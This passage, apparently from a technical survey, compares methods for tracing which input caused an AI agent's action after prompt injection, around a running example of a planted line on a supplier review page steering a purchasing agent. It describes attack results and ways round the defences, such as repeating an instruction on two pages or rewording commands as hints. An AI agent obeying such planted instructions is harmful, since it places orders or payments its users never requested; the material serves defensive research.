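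Sardianos and colleagues separate these questions in their design. They report causes first, then each agent's Shapley share, and finally which people or organisations must answer for the harm, based on what they could have foreseen and controlled. They call the Shapley shares "responsibility" and use "accountability" only for the last question. They also mention an experiment with human participants in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements of responsibility, so their system would report evidence and measurements but leave the verdict to others.

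Shapley shares have to add up to the total effect, so a larger share for one page means a smaller share for the rest. Responsibility has no fixed total, so whoever wrote page B can be fully responsible for planting the line while the company is also fully responsible for letting an agent that reads strangers' pages place orders unchecked.

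## Methods for estimating which input caused an action

The methods in this section change something and check whether the agent's action changes too, whereas LMLineage looked for text that resembled the output. The fastest make one rough comparison just before the agent acts, because software that has to decide whether to let the laptop order through has only a few seconds. Slower methods replay the run afterwards or change the numbers inside the model. An investigator with plenty of time can rerun the order thousands of times.

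### CausalArmor

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, present a guard that runs when an agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending an email or making a payment. The guard scores the user's request and each piece of outside content by removing it. If Y is the proposed action, the score of an input X is

[log P(Y | context) − log P(Y | context without X)] / length of Y

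where the length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the action. This is the remove-and-rerun test on a logarithmic scale, except that the software reads the probabilities from a model instead of counting the outcomes of many runs.

Suppose the order from supplier B has a probability of 0.90 with the full context, 0.60 without the company's request and 0.30 without review page B. Before dividing by length, the request scores log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 and page B scores log(0.90/0.30) = 1.10. The guard flags any outside text that scores higher than the request, so it flags page B. A company can make the guard stricter so that it also flags text scoring slightly below the request.

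The logarithm measures ratios. A fall from 0.003 to 0.001 gives the same score as a fall from 0.90 to 0.30, so a high score doesn't always mean a large effect in percentage points.

When the guard flags a page, a second model, told to remove instructions and keep relevant facts, rewrites it, and the agent then chooses its action again. False alarms do less harm this way than if the guard blocked the order immediately. For example, price list C could easily outscore a request to "order from the best supplier", because the agent couldn't identify a supplier without the list. A legitimate document would then be rewritten, but the agent could still place the right order if the prices survived. A flag therefore shows that a page influenced the action more than the request did, which can happen without an attack.

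The guard also masks the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged page, replacing it with a placeholder. In one banking example, a landlord's notice contained a planted claim that the agent had to make a transfer to see the full file. Cleaning the notice didn't stop the transfer, because the agent had already written that it needed to make it. Across the tests, attacks succeeded in 0.29% of cases with this masking and 1.75% without it. An ingestion checkpoint has to save the page and the reasoning before the guard changes them, or the guard will destroy evidence an investigator needs.

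Most providers of closed models don't let customers compute the probability of a chosen action. Kim and colleagues therefore score the inputs with a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, even when another model runs the agent. They cite research in which removal scores from models of very different sizes correlated at 0.94. They also tested several small models by counting how many attacks the guard stopped. It stopped most attacks with models above 8 billion parameters and nearly all with models above 12 billion. Those results are good enough for a guard, but an investigator would learn how page B affects Gemma, which may differ from how it affected the purchasing agent.

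On AgentDojo, the guard stopped almost all attacks. The ranges below cover three styles of injection, and the last column gives the running time without an attack as a multiple of the time without a defence.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, with guard | Tasks completed without an attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 |
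| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 |

The running time was 1.4 to 2 times normal under attack. Kim and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary tasks as small, though the two stronger models lost 6 to 7 percentage points.

The researchers also tested the guard with DoomArena, in which a language model plays the attacker. The attacker reads the conversation between a customer and a shopping agent and can rewrite the product database, including by deleting facts the agent needs. On 115 retail tasks, the guard cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker adapted to the conversation, but the researchers don't describe giving it any knowledge of the guard. They advise companies to keep the choice of small model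 secret or change it regularly, because an attacker who knew which model was used could practise against it.

An attacker can get around the guard more simply by repeating the whole instruction on two pages. If each page alone would have been enough to produce the order, both get low scores. This works even if, as Kim and colleagues argue, attacks in natural language usually depend on one decisive instruction. Their guard did catch attacks that spread the preparation over several steps. They suggest testing groups of inputs in future work, which would bring back the problem of choosing the groups.

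Their paper also includes a proof that limits the chance of a successful attack to

T × m × e^−(β + γ)

for a run of T steps with m harmful actions available. Here β is how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the suspicious text is gone, and γ is how much less the cleaned text favours a harmful action than the right one. With ten steps and five harmful actions, the limit drops below 100% only if β + γ exceeds about 3.9. The proof assumes that the cleaning worked, so it can't show that the guard cleaned the right page.

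### AttriGuard

Removing price list C takes away the prices as well as any instruction hidden among them. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to keep the information and remove only its power to steer the agent. They define the control effect of the agent's reading on a proposed tool call c as

log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability of the call given everything the agent has read, and p₀(c) is its probability given an ideal version of the same material that provides facts but can't direct anyone. If the order from supplier B has a probability of 0.90 with the original pages and 0.20 with the ideal versions, the control effect is log(0.90/0.20), or about 1.5. If the prices alone justify the order, the probability stays near 0.90 and the control effect is close to zero.

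Nobody can produce the ideal version, so AttriGuard approximates it with a language model that rewrites the pages. The model turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and direct address into reported speech. The hidden line on page B would become something like "The text states that AI agents should order from supplier B." A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons, so "payment is required to complete this task" becomes a claim that payment is relevant.

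The software then gives the agent's model the rewritten pages and the original record of its past actions, and prompts it for the next step. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the second run from diverging from the first for unrelated reasons. If the model proposes the same call again, the software allows the original call. If the model no longer uses that tool, the software blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

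If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request. This check is weak for the laptop order. Suppose the agent originally chose supplier B but chooses supplier A when it reads the weakened pages. The judging model receives the company's request and both orders but not the price list, so an order from either supplier looks like a sensible response.

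A blocked call doesn't show which page caused it either, because the software weakens all the pages at once. An investigator could weaken one page at a time, but pages that repeat one another would cause the same problem.

He et al. tested AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used AgentDojo and 400 attacks sampled from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. They report that no attack with fixed wording succeeded. The table shows AgentDojo results for two of the models. Attack success and task completion under attack are averaged over four styles of injection, while the times cover only one.

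| Measure | Gemini, no defence | Gemini, AttriGuard | Llama, no defence | Llama, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 57.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 42.7% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| Average time per task under attack | 11.5 s | 32.4 s | 14.2 s | 41.2 s |

CaMeL also stopped every attack in this comparison, but completed only 37–38% of ordinary tasks and took 105 to 165 seconds. AttriGuard roughly doubled the number of tokens Llama processed, not counting those processed by the extra model that rewrites pages and judges calls.

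AttriGuard makes more mistakes on long tasks because every legitimate call must pass a comparison. If each call has a 98% chance of passing, an 18-call task avoids a wrongful block only about 70% of the time. With AttriGuard, Llama completed roughly 20% fewer travel tasks, some of which needed up to 18 calls. He et al. attribute this to the model's unstable behaviour over long tasks. Each wrongful block is also a wrong attribution, because the software has treated random variation as the effect of something the agent read.

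The researchers then tested AttriGuard against a language model that received a description of the defence, saw which calls it had blocked, and rewrote its injection up to 200 times. On 61 AgentDojo cases, with AttriGuard on its strictest setting, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama. The same method raised the success rate against MELON, another defence that compares two runs, from 0% to 82% on Gemini. Allowing 500 attempts did not change AttriGuard's 6.6% rate on Gemini, but that rate represents only four cases and has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%.

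All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker replaced the command with a hint that more information was available there. He et al. argue that AttriGuard classified these visits correctly, because looking up more information could be a reasonable part of the user's task. Their argument is reasonable, but the page still influenced the agent, which would otherwise have had no reason to visit the site. Control effect covers only influence that comes from steering, so a forged price in list C would have a large influence on the order but almost no control effect.

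The tests also excluded cases where the user hands over the decision completely, for example by asking an agent to complete whatever tasks are in a file. If an attacker can edit the file, the agent will follow the attacker's list because the user told it to. Comparing runs can't reveal whether the list is genuine.

### What a record must hold for replay

An investigator working three months after a task has to rebuild the agent's model and context, which a guard running during the task already has. Shah requires the exact state from which the agent made each decision, and Sardianos and colleagues propose storing the other information needed in a "determinism capsule".

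| The record must hold | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each model call, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and the order of the pages | Page B's effect may change with whatever else the model reads |
| The exact model version | A newer model may ignore the hidden line |
| The sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | The model may choose among the same options with different probabilities |
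| Every tool result, as the model received it | The rerun depends on pages that may have changed, and may place another real order |

The replay needs the full text of these items, not just their hashes. The investigator should also keep the harness version and settings, since another version might truncate page B before the hidden line.

The first reruns should change nothing. Shah measures how often they reproduce the agent's original action and reports that rate alongside the results. If 90 out of 100 unchanged reruns order from supplier B, the investigator has a reasonable starting point for testing page B. If only three do, the low rate alone doesn't show whether the original order was a rare choice or the replay differs from the original run in some unknown way.

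Shah found that a model reproduced its actions exactly when it ran locally with a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. Companies that use a hosted model depend on the provider to keep the old version available.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's open-source software, Causal Agent Replay, can change a recorded run by asking the model to make a decision again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the context, or switching to another model. It then runs the agent from that point many times and measures how often the bad outcome occurs. The investigator has to supply a rule that defines a bad outcome and stand-ins for any tools that would have real effects.

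The software's automatic analysis only repeats decisions, without changing what the agent read, so it finds the step at which the agent became committed to an outcome. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains an instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The analysis identifies the decision to refund and shows its context, where a person can spot the injected instruction. To test whether that instruction mattered, the investigator would still have to replace or edit it and rerun the agent.

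Shah tested the method on small artificial models of a run, whose causes he had chosen. In one, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with a probability of 0.3 when repeated (a figure that follows from the total effect Shah gives). The bad outcome is certain if both steps stay as they were in the failed run, and has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the software repeats both. The total effect is therefore 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and each step should get a Shapley share of 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step.

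This shows that the calculation works when the answer is known, but not how accurate the software would be on a real agent that had read 20 web pages. The usual alternative is to ask a language model to read the log and name the faulty step, but Shah reports that the best such method found the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark for this task.

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a related method that uses a language model to suggest several corrections for each step, then reruns everything after that step. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. This is useful for repairing an agent, but it can wrongly count steps as responsible. If an irrelevant correction has a 10% chance of being followed by success, trying five gives a step that didn't cause the failure a 41% chance of being counted.

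### Changing only the stated source

Removing a statement shows whether its content mattered, and Liao and colleagues also test whether its source mattered. They add the same statement at the same place in two copies of the context, marking it as coming from a trusted current source in one and an untrusted external source in the other. For the purchasing agent, the statement might be "Supplier B is the approved supplier", attributed first to company policy and then to an unknown website. If the agent places different orders, the source label affected its choice.

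The researchers ran this test on their 450 artificial tasks. Changing the label changed the model's action in 5.4% of comparisons when the statement contradicted the right answer, and in 1.7% when it supported the right answer. They also measured how strongly each model favoured the right answer, using the log-odds of its tokens. A contradictory statement lowered this score by 2.08 with the trusted label and 1.10 with the untrusted one, so the untrusted label removed only about half of the statement's effect.

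Comparing actions only requires running the agent, but the scores require token probabilities, so most of the work used open models. The labels were also only text in the prompt, and a real agent might respond differently to a retrieved document or a tool result.

Someone also has to decide which sources may determine which choices. When three outside annotators classified a subset of the inputs, their exact labels agreed 67% of the time. An investigator could use the test to learn whether the purchasing agent's model tends to respect source labels, but would need to test the pages the agent read to explain the order it placed.

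### Editing activations inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the context. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) change these activations while the model is running, without changing the text.

They first collected runs in which an injection took over the agent and runs in which the agent resisted. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction d, which roughly represents being hijacked. During a new run, they edit the activations h of a chosen token:

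h → h − λ × max(0, h·d − μ) × d

Here h·d measures how far the activations point in the hijacked direction, μ is the average of this measure on harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The formula subtracts only the amount by which h·d exceeds μ, multiplied by λ.

Yu and colleagues then applied the same edit at different places in 96 AgentDojo runs for each of two models.

| Where they made the edit | Successful attacks, Qwen 2.5 7B | Successful attacks, Llama 3.1 8B |
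|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| The last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| The injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| A random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

An edit at the injected text or just before the action lowered the attack success rate by 50 to 56 percentage points, compared with about one point for an edit at a random token. This control shows that the method does more than generally disrupt the model. The agents still completed about 95% of ordinary tasks.

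This kind of test needs access to the model's internals. A hosted model usually returns only text and perhaps some probabilities, and doesn't let users change the values computed at layer 20. The purchasing company could use the method only with an open model or with the provider's help. The experiments used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which were much weaker than the best current agents.

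The test is also less informative about a single case than the averages suggest. On Qwen, 81 of the 96 attacks succeeded without an edit, and editing the injected text stopped 54 of those but not the other 27. So if an investigator edited the hidden line on page B and the agent still ordered from supplier B, the line could still have caused the order. If the order changed, the investigator would know that the decision was sensitive to the edit, but Yu and colleagues caution that such sensitivity doesn't establish how the unedited model reached its decision. The investigator must also know which text to edit. Editing the activations just before the action doesn't identify a page, because they combine information from the whole context.

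The researchers also found that a model can distinguish instructions from data internally without the distinction having much effect on its choice of tool. They replaced part of Qwen's activations with those from a request for a different tool, changing only the component along a direction that separates instructions from data. This never changed Qwen's choice of tool at layer 16, but changed it in 82% of cases at layer 18. A detector that reads activations might therefore show that the model had registered the hidden line as a command, but not whether the model obeyed it.

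A direction learned from one kind of source also worked poorly on others. One learned from artificial tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks through Slack messages or saved memories. The edit also didn't help when attackers adapted their injections to Llama, with success rates of 26.3% before the edit and 27.4% after.

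### HANSARD's levels of evidence

After these tests, an investigator still has to report how strong a claim the evidence supports. HANSARD, by Sardianos and colleagues, includes a scale that sets the strongest claim each kind of evidence permits.

| Level | Evidence | Strongest claim about the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | Page B is worth investigating |
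| E1 | A protected record with checks for changes and missing entries | Page B was in the context when the agent placed the order |
| E2 | E1 plus replays that show an effect, with a stated interval | Page B was a cause of the order |
| E3 | E2 plus matching records from independent organisations | A named person or company was behind page B |

For E2, the whole 95% interval has to lie above a threshold that the investigator states with the finding. If the agent chose supplier B in 90 of 100 replays with page B and 60 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is 0.30, with an interval from about 0.19 to 0.41. This result would meet E2 with a threshold of 0.10 but not with one of 0.20. A finding that page B was a cause should include the interval and threshold as well as the level, because E2 alone could describe a small effect or a large one.

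The scale helps prevent a weak finding from turning into an accusation. An investigator who finds no effect has to report which combinations they tried, and can't claim to have ruled out the page as a cause. The company also has to set up a protected record before anything goes wrong, because without one no later investigation can get beyond E0.

HANSARD also tries to detect missing entries. The recording software, which the agents don't control, numbers everything that passes through each channel, so a jump from entry 41 to entry 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. This doesn't help if page B entered through an unmonitored channel.

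Nobody has tested whether these levels lead to better conclusions. Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD an architecture rather than a system, and they report no experiments. The resources needed to record every channel and run the replays are also unknown.

### Comparing the methods

The methods answer different questions, so a company could reasonably use more than one.

| Method | What it needs | When it runs | Cost | Question it answers |
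|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Separately marked inputs and a small open model | Before a consequential action | 1.2 to 1.4 times the normal time without an attack | Did any outside text raise the action's probability more than the user's request did? |
| AttriGuard | The agent's model and another to rewrite text | Before every tool call | About 3 times the normal time | Would the agent make this call if its reading couldn't steer it? |
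| Causal Agent Replay | A complete record and the same model | After the event | Many reruns for each step | Which decision settled the outcome? |
| Source-label test | Control of the prompt, and token probabilities for the scores | Before deployment or after the event | At least two runs per statement | Does the stated source change the action? |
| Activation edits | The model's internals and earlier attack examples | During a run or rerun | One run per edit, plus preparation for each kind of source | Does changing this internal state change the action? |
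| HANSARD | Independent records and replays | Recording before the event, analysis after | Unknown | How strong a claim does the evidence allow? |

For the laptop order, the easiest useful evidence to obtain might be a CausalArmor score saved at the time. If page B scored far above the company's request, the investigator could test it first, rerunning the original model many times with the hidden line deleted and the rest of page B intact. AttriGuard's rewriting could also help test whether the line still mattered once it no longer read as a command.

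### Whether stopping attacks shows correct attribution

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a guard has found the right cause. PromptArmor, a defence that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, checks and cleans everything the agent reads without estimating which text influenced the action. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0 to 0.6% of attacks against PromptArmor succeeded, about the same as against CausalArmor. CausalArmor completed more ordinary tasks, 56.3% compared with 41.2%, and took about half the time, which suggests that CausalArmor chooses what to clean fairly well. But it could clean a harmless page along with the malicious one and still count as successful.

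Similarly, AttriGuard can stop a malicious payment without identifying the page that prompted it, and it may let through an action caused by a false fact. Attribution can also be correct when the defence fails, for example if CausalArmor flags the right page but the cleaning model fails to remove the malicious instruction.

AgentDojo provides a partial test of these methods because researchers know which text they planted. Many of its attacks request something the user never asked for, such as a payment to the attacker's account. If the agent makes that payment, the planted text is almost certainly the reason. Researchers could therefore count how often a method flags the planted text and how often it flags something else. The main tables for CausalArmor and AttriGuard don't include these counts. They report attack success, task completion and overhead. The counts would also cover only the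 easier cases. When a hidden line and an honest price list both favour supplier B, knowing that the line was planted doesn't show how much it influenced the order.

Of the tests described here, only Shah's artificial runs have exactly known causes, and they are far simpler than a real agent's work. The tasks by Liao and colleagues could provide a more realistic check. The researchers scored every combination of a task's inputs on open models, so their results show how adding or removing any group of inputs changes the model's score. Running a faster method on the same tasks and models could show whether it ranks the inputs correctly, including those that matter only together.
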